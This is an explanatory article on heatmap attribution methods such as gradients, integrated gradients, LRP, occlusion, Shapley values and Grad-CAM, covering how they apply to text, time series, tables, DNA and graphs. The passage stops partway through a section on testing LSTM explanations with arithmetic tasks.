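# Heatmap Explanations for Text, Time Series, Tables and Graphs

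## What is a heatmap explanation, and how is one computed?

A heatmap explanation is a picture of how much each part of a model's input contributed to one of the model's outputs. An explanation method gives each part a number, and a colour scale turns that number into a colour shown on or beside the input. If a classifier labels a photograph "dog", the pixels of the dog's muzzle might be red and those of the lawn pale. Analysts now colour the words of a review, the readings of a sensor, the fields of a loan application and the atoms of a molecule in the same way.

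Researchers first used nearly all the methods on photographs, between 2013 and 2017, when deep neural networks had become good at naming objects but their outputs came without an explanation. Simonyan and colleagues coloured pixels by the gradient of the class score. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over the picture and recorded how far the score fell. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) passed the score backwards through the network, layer by layer. Grad-CAM followed in 2016, and integrated gradients and SHAP in 2017. These methods still form the core of the field, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of present practice, builds its taxonomy around them.

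### What the scores refer to

The model is a function f that takes d numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d), and returns one number, f(x). An attribution is a set of d scores, R₁ to R_d, one for each part of the input. A score is positive if that part pushed the output up and negative if it pushed the output down.

The target is the output that a heatmap explains. A classifier with ten classes has ten outputs, and each has its own heatmap. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, illustrate this with a handwritten 3. In the heatmap for "9", the blank gap at the upper left, where a 9 would close its loop, counts against that class, while the blank gap at the lower left counts for it.

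A contribution also has to be measured against something. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that when people blame a cause, they implicitly imagine its absence. They define attribution relative to a baseline x′, a reference input that represents this absence, such as a black image for a photograph. Even in a simple model, different baselines can give different attributions, each correct for its own comparison. Sarpong and Commey take f = x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each part ½. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives the first part 0 and the second 1, because only the second differs from the baseline.

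Many methods aim for conservation, meaning that the scores add up to f(x), or to f(x) − f(x′) if the method uses a baseline x′. This property is also called completeness, efficiency or summation to delta. It lets a reader treat the scores as shares of a total, but it does not guarantee that the shares are sensible. Bach and colleagues show this with a rule that splits the output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. The scores add up to the output, but they all have the same sign as it, so they cannot show evidence against the prediction.

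A heatmap explains a single prediction. Explaining a whole model is a different task. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, describe one approach, which is to search for the input that maximizes an output. The resulting prototype may show what the model counts as a typical bicycle, but it is little help in explaining the prediction for a particular borderline photograph. Wheels and handlebars may distinguish bicycles on average, but if a wall hides both, the classifier must have relied on something else, perhaps the rider.

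### Methods that use the gradient

A single artificial neuron is enough to compare the methods. Let f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(3x₁ − x₂), where ReLU (the rectified linear unit, a standard function in neural networks) returns its argument if positive and zero otherwise. At the input (2, 1), the argument is 6 − 1 = 5, so the output is 5.

The simplest score is the gradient:

Rᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

Here the gradient is (3, −1). It measures how fast the output would change if an input changed slightly, which differs from how much that input contributed to the output. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) illustrate the difference with an investment example in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. Suppose future capital is 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second, and someone has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The gradient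 is larger for the second investment, so the next dollar should go there, but the first investment supplies $105,000 of the final $115,000.

Multiplying by the input turns the rate into an amount:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

For the neuron, gradient×input gives (6, −1), which adds up to 5. The method fails where the function is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient×input is also zero, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

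Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ evaluated at x′ + α(x − x′), dα

In the flat example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, as it should be. For the neuron with a zero baseline, the line runs through the points (2α, α). The sum inside the ReLU is 5α, which is positive all along the line, so the gradient is constant and the scores are again (6, −1). For a real network, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough, and they advise checking that the scores add up to the difference in output.

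They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind to meet a short list of axioms. Later researchers found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) recount in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. That paper then proves uniqueness under four other sets of axioms, each within a stated class of methods, so the theoretical case for the method still holds, but under more conditions.

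### Passing the output backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the output and hands it down one layer at a time. Let aᵢ be the activation of neuron i, wᵢⱼ the weight from i to neuron j in the layer above, and zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ what i sent to j during the prediction. The epsilon rule gives each lower neuron a share of the upper neuron's relevance in proportion to what it sent:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ zᵢⱼ / (Σₖ zₖⱼ + ε · sign(Σₖ zₖⱼ)) ] · Rⱼ

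The small number ε keeps the denominator away from zero but makes conservation slightly inexact. In the example, x₁ contributed 6 and x₂ contributed −1, for a total of 5. With ε negligible, the scores are (6/5)·5 = 6 and (−1/5)·5 = −1.

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) and Ancona and colleagues prove that the epsilon rule gives the same scores as gradient×input in networks whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, provided that biases (the constants a neuron adds to its sum) also receive a share of the score. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) derives the same equivalence in a different way. The equivalence fails with other activation functions. A sigmoid, for example, outputs 0.5 when its input is 0, so the ratio of output to input, which the epsilon rule uses in place of the slope, can become very large. Ancona and colleagues found that the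 scores then concentrate on a few features.

Biases are worth a closer look because they decide whether the scores add up. Sundararajan and colleagues describe two networks that compute the same function:

- ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At (3, 1), both networks return 1. If the epsilon rule assigns a share of the score to the biases, it gives (3, −1) for both networks, and the remaining −1 goes to the bias, which the heatmap doesn't show. If it assigns the biases nothing, the input scores add up to 1, but they differ between the networks, with (1.5, −0.5) for the first and (2, −1) for the second. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this dependence on a network's internal structure a defect of LRP.

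LRP is a family of rules. The alpha-beta rule weights positive and negative contributions separately. With the settings that Samek and colleagues used in 2015 (α = 2, β = −1), it would give (10, −5) for the example neuron, which also adds up to 5. Practitioners often mix rules across layers. The gates of recurrent networks and the attention units of transformers need their own rules.

### Removing parts

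Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the model. It replaces one part with a baseline value and records the change:

Rᵢ = f(x) − f(x with part i replaced)

Setting x₁ to 0 in the example gives ReLU(−1) = 0, which lowers the output by 5. Setting x₂ to 0 gives ReLU(6) = 6, which raises the output by 1. The scores are (5, −1), and they add up to 4.

Occlusion tests each part with everything else in place. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game, tests it in every company. Let v(S) be the output when only the parts in the set S are present. Then

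φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

This is the average change that part i makes when the parts are added in random order. In the example, x₁ adds 6 if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its value is 5.5. x₂ adds 0 if it comes first and −1 if it comes second, so its value is −0.5. The two values sum to 5.

Exact computation needs the output for all 2ᵈ sets, which Sarpong and Commey judge generally infeasible beyond about 20 parts. Lundberg and Lee's 2017 framework, SHAP, made the idea practical. Its general-purpose version, KernelSHAP, samples some of the sets and fits a weighted linear model whose coefficients estimate the Shapley values. The user still has to choose whether to replace an absent part with a fixed baseline value, a value drawn from other data, or a value consistent with the remaining parts, and this choice can change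 the scores a good deal.

### A coarse map for image networks

Grad-CAM is the method most closely tied to pictures. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images in those years, turns a picture into a stack of small grids, or feature maps, each recording where some pattern appears. Grad-CAM takes the last stack. It averages the gradient of the class score over each grid Aᵏ to get a weight αₖ, adds up the weighted grids and discards whatever is negative:

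L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ), with αₖ = (1/Z) · Σ over positions of ∂f/∂Aᵏ

Z is the number of positions in a grid. The software then enlarges L to the size of the picture. The result is a smooth blob over the relevant region. It shows no negative evidence, and conservation generally does not hold at the level of pixels. The method does not apply to the example neuron because it has no grid.

### Why the answers differ

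| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Gradient×input | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Occlusion to zero | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| Shapley value, zero baseline | 5.5 | −0.5 | 5 |

The scores differ because of the ReLU. On the straight line from the baseline to the input, the neuron behaves like the plain sum 3x₁ − x₂, so methods that follow that line, or use only the input itself, credit x₁ with its full 6. Occlusion removes x₁ but keeps x₂. The sum drops to −1, which the ReLU replaces with 0, so the output falls by 5 instead of 6. The Shapley value averages the effect of removing x₁ when x₂ is present and when it is absent.

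No method that gives each part a single score can fully capture interactions between parts. Removing x₁ lowers the model's output by 5, removing x₂ raises it by 1, and removing both lowers it by 5. No two scores can add up to match all three effects, because 5 and −1 make 4. Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that none of the methods they compare can predict the effect of removing every possible group of parts unless the model behaves linearly.

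On real models, different methods can give very different explanations. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement is informative about the model only if the methods share the same baseline and notion of absence. That seems right, and it means that a heatmap is hard to interpret without a stated method and baseline.

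Speed also matters in practice. In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues timed three methods on VGG-16, a standard image network. LRP produced about 204 explanations a second, integrated gradients 5.8 and occlusion 2.4. Occlusion reran the network for every patch, while LRP needed only one forward and one backward pass.

### From scores to colours

A pixel has three scores, one for each colour channel, and a word in a language model has one score for every number in its embedding. Adding these scores gives the pixel or word a single score that keeps the sign. Early gradient maps instead took the scores' overall magnitude, which has no sign, so evidence against the prediction looked the same as evidence for it.

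Heatmaps usually show signed scores on a colour scale, with red for positive, blue for negative and a neutral shade for zero. Sundararajan and colleagues colour supporting words red in one figure, but in another, which shows a retina, they use green for support and red for opposition.

Software then normalises the scores, commonly by dividing them all by the largest absolute value so that they lie between −1 and 1. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, displays its LRP scores on this range. Normalisation makes faint heatmaps visible but removes their scale. At the input (0.02, 0.01), the example neuron outputs 0.05 instead of 5, with scores of 0.06 and −0.01, yet its normalised heatmap is identical to the earlier one. Colour strength is therefore comparable within one heatmap but not between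 two. Some programs also clip the largest scores so that a single extreme value does not leave everything else pale. Sarpong and Commey ask authors to report all such steps, along with any smoothing or thresholding.

### Faithful or merely plausible

A heatmap is faithful if it reflects what the model actually used, and plausible if it matches what people think should matter. A heatmap can have either property without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, and the word "charles" came out as evidence for a yes-or-no question. This seems implausible, but it may well accurately reflect a faulty association the network learned in training. A heatmap that neatly covers the dog in a photo is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the model relied on the lawn. Ancona and colleagues warn that judging heatmaps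 by eye favours methods that meet the viewer's expectations.

Two kinds of test try to measure faithfulness directly. The deletion test removes input parts in order of their scores, highest first, and tracks the model's output after each removal. The faster the output falls compared with removal in random order, the better the scores identify what the model relied on. The test began as "pixel flipping", in which Bach and colleagues switched pixels in black-and-white images of digits to their opposite value. In 2015, Samek and colleagues extended it to colour photographs by overwriting small squares with random values. On three image collections, LRP produced the steepest fall, and on one of them the plain gradient did worse than random order. A known weakness of the test is that an image full of random squares is unlike anything the model saw in training.

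The ground-truth test uses cases where the tester knows in advance which parts of the input carry the signal. Sarpong and Commey describe a version for text by Bastings and colleagues, who planted a telltale word in the training data, confirmed that the trained model relied on it, and then checked whether each method ranked that word near the top. The confirmation step is essential because a planted word that the model ignores can't serve as ground truth for what the model used.

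## What is lost when the input is not a picture?

The example neuron in the previous section had two inputs with no stated meaning. They could be the brightness of two pixels, two sensor readings or two fields of a loan application, and the scores would be the same. Most attribution formulas need only numbers going in and a number coming out, though Grad-CAM, the main exception, also needs a grid. Schlegel and Keim (2021), in *Time Series Model Attribution Visualizations as Explanations*, note that analysts can therefore generate attributions for every input of every model. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, describe software that runs the same methods on tables, signals and images and changes only whether it draws the results as a heatmap or a bar chart. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists image classification,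 text generation and answering questions about pictures among the uses of integrated gradients.

Once a heatmap's scores have been calculated, the difficulty is in saying what each one refers to and whether it is right. Pictures make this easier because nearby pixels belong together, people can name the regions, a grey or blurred patch can stand in for missing content, and almost anyone can check what the colours cover. Other kinds of data lack at least one of these advantages, and pictures sometimes do too.

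### Neighbours

Take an invented loan model that multiplies each of six columns by a weight and adds up the results. For one applicant the scores are +5 for income, +4 for savings, +2 for years in the job, 0 for age, −3 for debts and −5 for missed payments, which makes 3 in total. Here are the same scores as a strip of colour, with the columns in two different orders:

| Place in the strip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
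|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First order | Income | Savings | Years in job | Age | Debts | Missed payments |
| Colour | deep red | red | pale red | white | blue | deep blue |
| Second order | Income | Missed payments | Savings | Debts | Years in job | Age |
| Colour | deep red | deep blue | red | blue | pale red | white |

The first strip seems to have a red region and a blue region, and the second has stripes. The applicant, the model and the scores are the same in both, so neither pattern means anything. As Schlegel and Keim point out, tables have no neighbourhoods because their columns can usually be put in any order, and correlations between columns don't depend on which ones are adjacent.

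Suppose someone ran the same experiment on photographs, scrambling the pixels of every picture in an identical way. A network in which every pixel feeds every neuron could learn just as well from the scrambled pictures, and its attributions would be as good as before, but a person would see only coloured noise. Unscrambling the heatmap would make it readable again, whereas a table has no correct order to restore.

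Some methods also depend directly on which values are neighbours. A blurred copy of a picture is a common baseline, and blurring mixes each value with those around it. In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) adapted this to tables by blurring each row under 1,000 random column orders and averaging the results. The blurred baseline performed almost identically to a constant one. They explain that blurring reduces the differences between values, so a strong blur approaches a constant. Any benefit that blur has on photographs from preserving the rough layout of a scene is lost on tables, which have no such layout.

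Time series, text and DNA have neighbours only along one line, and the parts that work together may be far apart. *AttnGen* (2026), a study of DNA classifiers, notes that regulatory elements often combine motifs (short patterns of letters, many of them protein-binding sites) that lie tens or hundreds of letters apart. This is a problem for Grad-CAM because it averages gradients, which gives a pattern the same weight wherever it occurs. In DNA, a motif's effect can depend on whether it sits at the centre of a region and on which other motifs are nearby.

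Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2022), in *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models*, tested Grad-CAM on simulated DNA with motifs at known positions and found that it located them poorly. Multiplying each position's activation by its own gradient, at the same layer, worked much better for one network design and better in four of five cell types for another. A Grad-CAM variant had come out ahead in an earlier test, but the model there had to find only one short motif in each simulated sequence, which a single filter could probably recognise without context.

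Pictures can also fail on this point. If a classifier relies on an overall colour cast or a texture that fills the frame, the evidence has no outline, and a heatmap that highlights one compact region would misrepresent it.

### Units that people recognise

A viewer can't interpret a single pixel, but software can group pixels into superpixels, which are patches of similar colour. *TS-MULE* (2021), which adapts an image method to forecasting models, observes that superpixels usually correspond to objects that people can interpret. A heatmap can then give a score to a recognisable part of the picture, such as an ear or a wheel.

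Other inputs come in units that are harder to name:

- An embedding dimension is one of the hundreds or thousands of numbers that represent a word inside a language model, and it usually has no name.
- A word piece may be a fragment such as "believ", which a reader has to join to its neighbours before it means anything.
- A single time point is one reading. In a heartbeat recording, the shape of a spike matters, and one reading has no shape.
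- A one-hot column holds a 1 if a category applies and a 0 if not. A field for city becomes one column for Paris, another for Rome and so on, and a score for "Rome = 0" is a score for not living in Rome.
- An edge is a connection between two nodes of a graph, such as a chemical bond between two atoms. It has no existence apart from the things it connects, so its score is hard to separate from theirs.

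The usual remedy is to group inputs, in ways that depend on the data type. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) lists superpixels for images, contiguous windows for time series, and single columns or sets of columns for tables. *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)* (2023) applies LRP and Grad-CAM directly to sensor signals from machine monitoring, but groups the time points for SHAP and LIME. LIME switches parts of an input on and off and fits a simple model to the results. The paper tries both windows of equal length and segments cut so that the values in each stay as close as possible to their average. Equal windows can split a single event, such as a heartbeat, into two segments that share the credit for it. TS-MULE concludes that a general way to segment time series is hard to find because good segmentation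 depends on domain knowledge.

For some models, masking part of the input also changes how the rest is split into tokens. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (Han and Kim, 2026) studied two language models for DNA. HyenaDNA treats each letter as a token, while DNABERT-2 merges frequent letter combinations into longer tokens. DNABERT-2 encoded random stretches of 512 letters in 111.5 tokens on average. After Han and Kim replaced 100 of the letters with N, the symbol for an unknown base, the same stretches took 253.1 tokens. A change in the output could therefore come from losing those letters or from splitting the remaining ones differently.

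### A stand-in for absence

A model with a fixed number of inputs needs a value for every one, so no part can simply be left out. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) makes this point about pictures, where people fill the gap with pixels they hope are meaningless. Ancona and colleagues note that the placeholder is also a valid input, so the model can't distinguish a missing part from one that happens to have that value.

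The compromise is often tolerable with photographs, because a grey square looks like something standing in front of the object. For text, time series, tables and graphs, the possible replacements have more specific problems.

A zero vector in place of a word's embedding generally corresponds to no word in the vocabulary. In a table, zero may be an ordinary category, as in Haug and colleagues' example of a column with the codes 0, 1, 2 and 3.

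A **mask token** is a special symbol that replaces hidden words when some language models are trained. Because these models have learned to handle the token, it is a better stand-in for a removed word than most, but only for models trained with it. *DocXEval* (2026) compared stand-ins for LayoutLMv3, a model that uses a document's words, their positions on the page and its image. The model's performance was least sensitive to the mask token for words, a zero embedding for positions and, in general, an average picture for the image. *T-MoXAI* (2026) applies the idea to sequences of medical or other records over time, using learned mask tokens for missing time steps to keep the inputs close to those the model was trained on.

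A sensor reading of zero can be very informative. It can be an actual temperature, or a flat line on a heart monitor that signals an emergency. Schlegel and Keim report tests that used zero, the mean and the inverse of a signal, because no value was obviously uninformative.

Deleting an atom from a molecule's graph also removes its bonds. Dimethyl ether, for example, consists of two carbon groups joined by an oxygen atom. Deleting the oxygen splits the graph in two, and the model's output may change as much because of the split as because of the missing oxygen.

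Choosing a baseline is a problem for photographs too. Integrated gradients multiplies by the difference between input and baseline, so a pixel that equals the baseline must score zero. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) demonstrates that a black baseline leaves black pixels unhighlighted. This matters a great deal for melanoma, which is strongly associated with dark colour. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) explains that a black baseline would give a dark lesion almost no importance. A grey baseline causes the same problem for grey pixels, which the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) illustrates with those on a house.

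*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) defines a baseline as having "basic missingness" if the model's score for the class is near zero. "Semantic missingness" also requires the baseline to resemble real data. Black, blurred and noisy medical images fail this second requirement.

### Shuffled DNA as a reference

A DNA model typically receives each letter as four numbers, with a 1 for the letter present (A, C, G or T) and 0 for the other three. Neither four zeros nor four values of 0.25 represents an actual letter.

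Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) introduced DeepLIFT in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. It works backwards through a network much like LRP, but distributes the difference between the output for the input and the output for a reference. They proposed choosing the reference by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits on a black background, they used zeros, the background value. For DNA, they used either the average letter frequencies or shuffled copies of the sequence.

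The usual shuffle keeps the count of every adjacent pair of letters. For example, it can turn ACGCATG into ATGCACG. Both contain AC, AT, CA, CG, GC and TG once each, but only the original contains the pattern GCAT. *Tutorial A3*, in the documentation of the genomics toolkit tangermeme, says that a reference should ideally be a biologically plausible sequence for which the model does not predict the activity in question. Shuffling is meant to meet both conditions by breaking up motifs while preserving the sequence's basic composition, including adjacent pairs of C and G, which matter because cells attach methyl groups to them.

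One shuffled copy is not enough, because wherever it happens to have the same letter as the original, the score is zero by definition, even inside an important motif. Averaging over many copies removes most of these accidental gaps. In the benchmark by Prakash and colleagues, DeepLIFT consistently found the motifs better with multiple shuffled references than with zeros or letter frequencies, and the gains tapered off after 20 shuffles. This is good evidence, but they built the simulated sequences by placing motifs in shuffled DNA. The shuffled references therefore resembled the true background unusually closely, which may have exaggerated their advantage.

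Shuffled sequences have largely become the reference in practice. *Multiscale footprints reveal the organization of cis-regulatory elements* uses 20 shuffles per sequence. *A deep learning model captures position-specific effects of plant regulatory sequences* uses 10 and does not shuffle masked stretches, so they score zero. *EssTFNet*, a model that predicts essential human genes, still uses letter frequencies. According to the tangermeme documentation, nobody really knows the best reference, partly because there is no clear way to evaluate one.

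Masking with N can go badly wrong, although it looks simpler. Han and Kim trained classifiers to recognise binding sites of five proteins and then replaced every letter with N. For the protein MAX the score fell to 0.032, as it should. For CTCF it was 0.596, still high enough to predict a binding site. As they masked more of the CTCF sequences, the average score first fell from 0.676 to 0.555, then climbed to 0.767 with a quarter of the letters masked. The Ns themselves were evidently raising the score. Running the model once on a fully masked input is enough to detect this problem.

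Shuffling also can't reveal the importance of anything it preserves. For the protein TBP, Han and Kim's classifier scored shuffled binding sites 0.724 higher than non-binding sequences, while real binding sites averaged 0.745. Letter composition alone seems to account for most of the prediction. A heatmap computed against shuffled references would explain only the small remainder that depends on letter order.

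A good reference doesn't fix every method either. Integrated gradients follows a straight line from the reference to the input. Halfway between a black image and a photograph is a darker photograph, but a position that changes from A to C is half of each at that point. Prakash and colleagues found that the model's output could behave erratically on such mixtures, and that integrated gradients sometimes did worse than gradient×input.

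### A viewer who can check

Theissler, Spinnato and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI for Time Series Classification*, suspect that explanation research favours images partly because explanations of images are easy to check. If a classifier labels a picture "rooster" and the heatmap covers the comb, anyone can see that this makes sense. A time series often means little without domain knowledge. If the heatmap highlights a short stretch of an electrocardiogram (ECG), a cardiologist may recognise that part of the heartbeat, but most people will not.

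Schlegel and Keim describe heatmaps of signals in which highly relevant time points sit right next to irrelevant ones. These are hard to interpret even for experts, who expect a model to have learned patterns rather than isolated instants. User studies can test whether people read such heatmaps correctly.

Pictures have less of an advantage than they seem to. Few people can judge a heatmap on a tissue slide or a retinal scan, and even with the rooster, the viewer confirms only that the heatmap is plausible.

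In one DNA example, an expert judging the heatmap by eye would probably be misled. For the protein SP1, Han and Kim found the highest integrated-gradients score at position 5 of a 512-letter window, while the known motif was at position 244. The heatmap is implausible, but it more likely missed the motif because of the classifier than because of integrated gradients. The classifier gave random sequences an average score of 0.946, higher than the 0.917 it gave real binding sites, so a sequence hardly needed the motif to score highly.

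| Data | Neighbours | Recognisable unit | Stand-in for absence | Who can check by eye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | In two dimensions | Region | Grey or blur, with exceptions | Almost anyone; specialists for medical images |
| Text | Along the sentence, with distant links | Word | Mask token, if the model was trained with one | Readers of the language |
| Time series | Along time, but not across channels | Segment, if cut well | No general choice | Usually specialists |
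| DNA | Along the sequence, with distant links | Known motif | Average over shuffled copies | Specialists |
| Table row | None | Column, or a whole group of one-hot columns | Values typical of the data | People who know the fields |
| Graph | Along edges, with no fixed layout | Node or familiar group of nodes | Deletion, which alters the structure | Specialists, for molecules |

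## How are words scored in a text classifier?

In a text classifier, a word's score is usually the sum of the scores for the numbers in its embedding. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) was the first paper to apply LRP to text. It used embeddings with 300 numbers per word, so a 400-word document had 120,000 scores before summing and 400 after.

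That study and most later ones up to 2019 dealt with convolutional and recurrent networks. Transformers have since replaced both in most text applications, so the experiments are dated, but current recurrent models still use the rules developed in them.

### Words that count against a class

Suppose a classifier scores each word as 3x₁ − x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the two numbers in the word's embedding, and adds up the word scores to get its score for "positive review". The weights are the same as the example neuron's. If the embedding of "superb" is (2, 1), its numbers contribute 6 and −1, so the word scores 5. If the embedding of "dull" is (−1, 2), its numbers contribute −3 and −2, so the word scores −5.

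Early work on text often used the squared gradient instead:

R(word) = Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)²

The gradient is (3, −1) for both words, so both score 9 + 1 = 10. In a real network, the gradient differs from word to word, but the score is still a sum of squares and so is never negative. The lowest scores mark words with little influence, and no score can show that a word counts against the class.

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) lists other ways to reduce a gradient to one number: the sum of absolute values, the length of the vector, the mean, and the dot product with the embedding. The mean can be positive or negative, but in the example it is 1 for both words. The dot product is gradient×input summed over the embedding, which gives 5 and −5. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) points out that the dot product also equals the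 gradient for the word's own entry in a one-hot vector, so it measures how fast the output would change if the word were slightly more present.

*Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) used both squared gradients and LRP to score every word in 2,210 test sentences from film reviews for the class "very positive". The ten words with the highest squared gradients included "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully", and the lowest were words like "into" and "that". The words with the highest LRP scores included "funnier", "charm" and "polished", and those with the lowest included "wrong", "forgettable" and "lacking".

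Unsigned scores are still useful for finding telltale words, because the user mainly needs to know where such a word is and can find out afterwards which way it pushes the prediction. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) uses the length of the gradient because Bastings and colleagues had found it the most faithful method for locating these words in BERT, an early transformer.

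### Deleting words from newsgroup posts

The 2016 experiments used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from twenty discussion groups on subjects such as space, medicine and motorcycles. The network slid 800 filters along each post, each covering two neighbouring words, and kept each filter's highest value. It computed the twenty topic scores from those 800 values and put 80.19% of the test posts in the right group. LRP used the epsilon rule for the sums. It passed all of a filter's relevance to the position where the filter's highest value occurred, so a word that contributed to none of these values scored zero.

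Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, extended the work to three networks, with filters covering one, two or three words. They took the 4,963 test posts of at least 100 words, deleted up to 50 words from each by setting the embeddings to zero, and tracked the accuracy in three experiments:

- In posts that the network had classified correctly, they deleted the words with the highest scores for the true topic first. Accuracy fell fastest with LRP. Squared gradients also did better than random deletion.
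- In misclassified posts, they deleted the words with the lowest scores for the true topic first, which should remove the evidence against it. Accuracy rose most with LRP, and squared gradients did worse than random deletion.
- In misclassified posts, they deleted the words with the highest scores for the wrongly predicted topic first. Accuracy again rose most with LRP.

Squared gradients fail in the second experiment because squaring removes the sign. The words with the lowest scores barely affect the network, so deleting them has even less effect than deleting words at random.

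Arras and colleagues also compared the two-word network with a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that here used weighted word counts. The two were almost equally accurate, at 80.19% and 80.10%, but their heatmaps looked quite different. The SVM gave large scores to "the", "is" and "of" when the target was medicine, and "henry" was its thirteenth-strongest word for space. The name occurred 201 times in the training posts, and 79.1% of those occurrences were in the space group.

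Arras and colleagues conclude that the neural network is more explainable than the SVM. But the SVM is a linear model, so its scores are practically exact and its heatmaps are faithful. They look implausible because the SVM really had learned these odd associations.

### A rule for gates

A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and carries a memory forward. In the long short-term memory network (LSTM), the standard recurrent design of the 2010s, gates control that memory. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current word and its own previous output. If c is the memory, u the new content, and F, I and O the forget, input and output gates, each step computes

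cₜ = Fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + Iₜ · uₜ

yₜ = Oₜ · tanh(cₜ)

The epsilon rule can divide relevance between the two terms of the sum, but LRP needs another rule for products such as Iₜ · uₜ, because neither factor contributes a separate amount to the result.

*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) compared four rules for dividing relevance between a gate and the signal it multiplies. In the table, g is the gate, s is the signal, and R is the relevance of their product. The last two columns show the results for g = 0.9, s = −0.6 and R = −0.54, where R equals the product.

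| Rule | Gate receives | Signal receives | Gate, example | Signal, example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-takes-all | 0 | R | 0 | −0.54 |
| Proportional | R · g/(g + s) | R · s/(g + s) | −1.62 | 1.08 |
| Absolute | As above, with absolute values of g and s | As above, with absolute values of g and s | −0.324 | −0.216 |
| Half | R/2 | R/2 | −0.27 | −0.27 |

All four rules conserve relevance, so conservation is not a reason to choose one over another. The proportional rule works poorly when the gate and signal have opposite signs, because the denominator shrinks, the shares grow, and the negative signal can be counted as positive evidence.

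The signal-takes-all rule comes from the 2017 study of film reviews. Arras and colleagues argue that the rule still accounts for the gate. A nearly closed gate makes the product small, so the layer above sends little relevance back to the product.

Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) add a mathematical argument in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*. They look for the nearest point at which the product of gate and signal would be zero. A sigmoid gate never quite reaches zero, so only the signal can make the product zero, and it therefore receives all the credit. The argument is exact if the signal is linear or passes through a ReLU, and approximate for the tanh function in a standard LSTM.

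The same analysis shows how forget gates make early words fainter in the heatmap. In a simplified LSTM, an early word's relevance is multiplied by all the later forget gates. If each gate is 0.9, a word 20 steps back receives only about 12% of the relevance it would receive with the gates fully open.

### A test with known answers

Nobody knows the correct scores for the words of a film review, so the 2019 comparison started with arithmetic tasks, where the correct scores are known. Each input was a sequence of positions, each with two slots. At two random positions, the first slot held a number and the second held zero. At every other position, the first slot held zero and the second held a random number that the network had to ignore. In one task the network had to add the two numbers in the first slots, and in the other it had to subtract the later number from the earlier one.

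Arras and colleagues trained 50 LSTMs for each task, each with a single memory cell and 17 adjustable parameters. The training sequences had 4 to 10 positions, and the 2,500 test sequences had 13 or 14. All the networks solved their task almost perfectly, with a mean squared error below 0.0001, so the correct attribution was known. For addition, each number's score should equal the number itself. For subtraction, the second number's score should be that number with its sign reversed. In both tasks, every other position should score zero.

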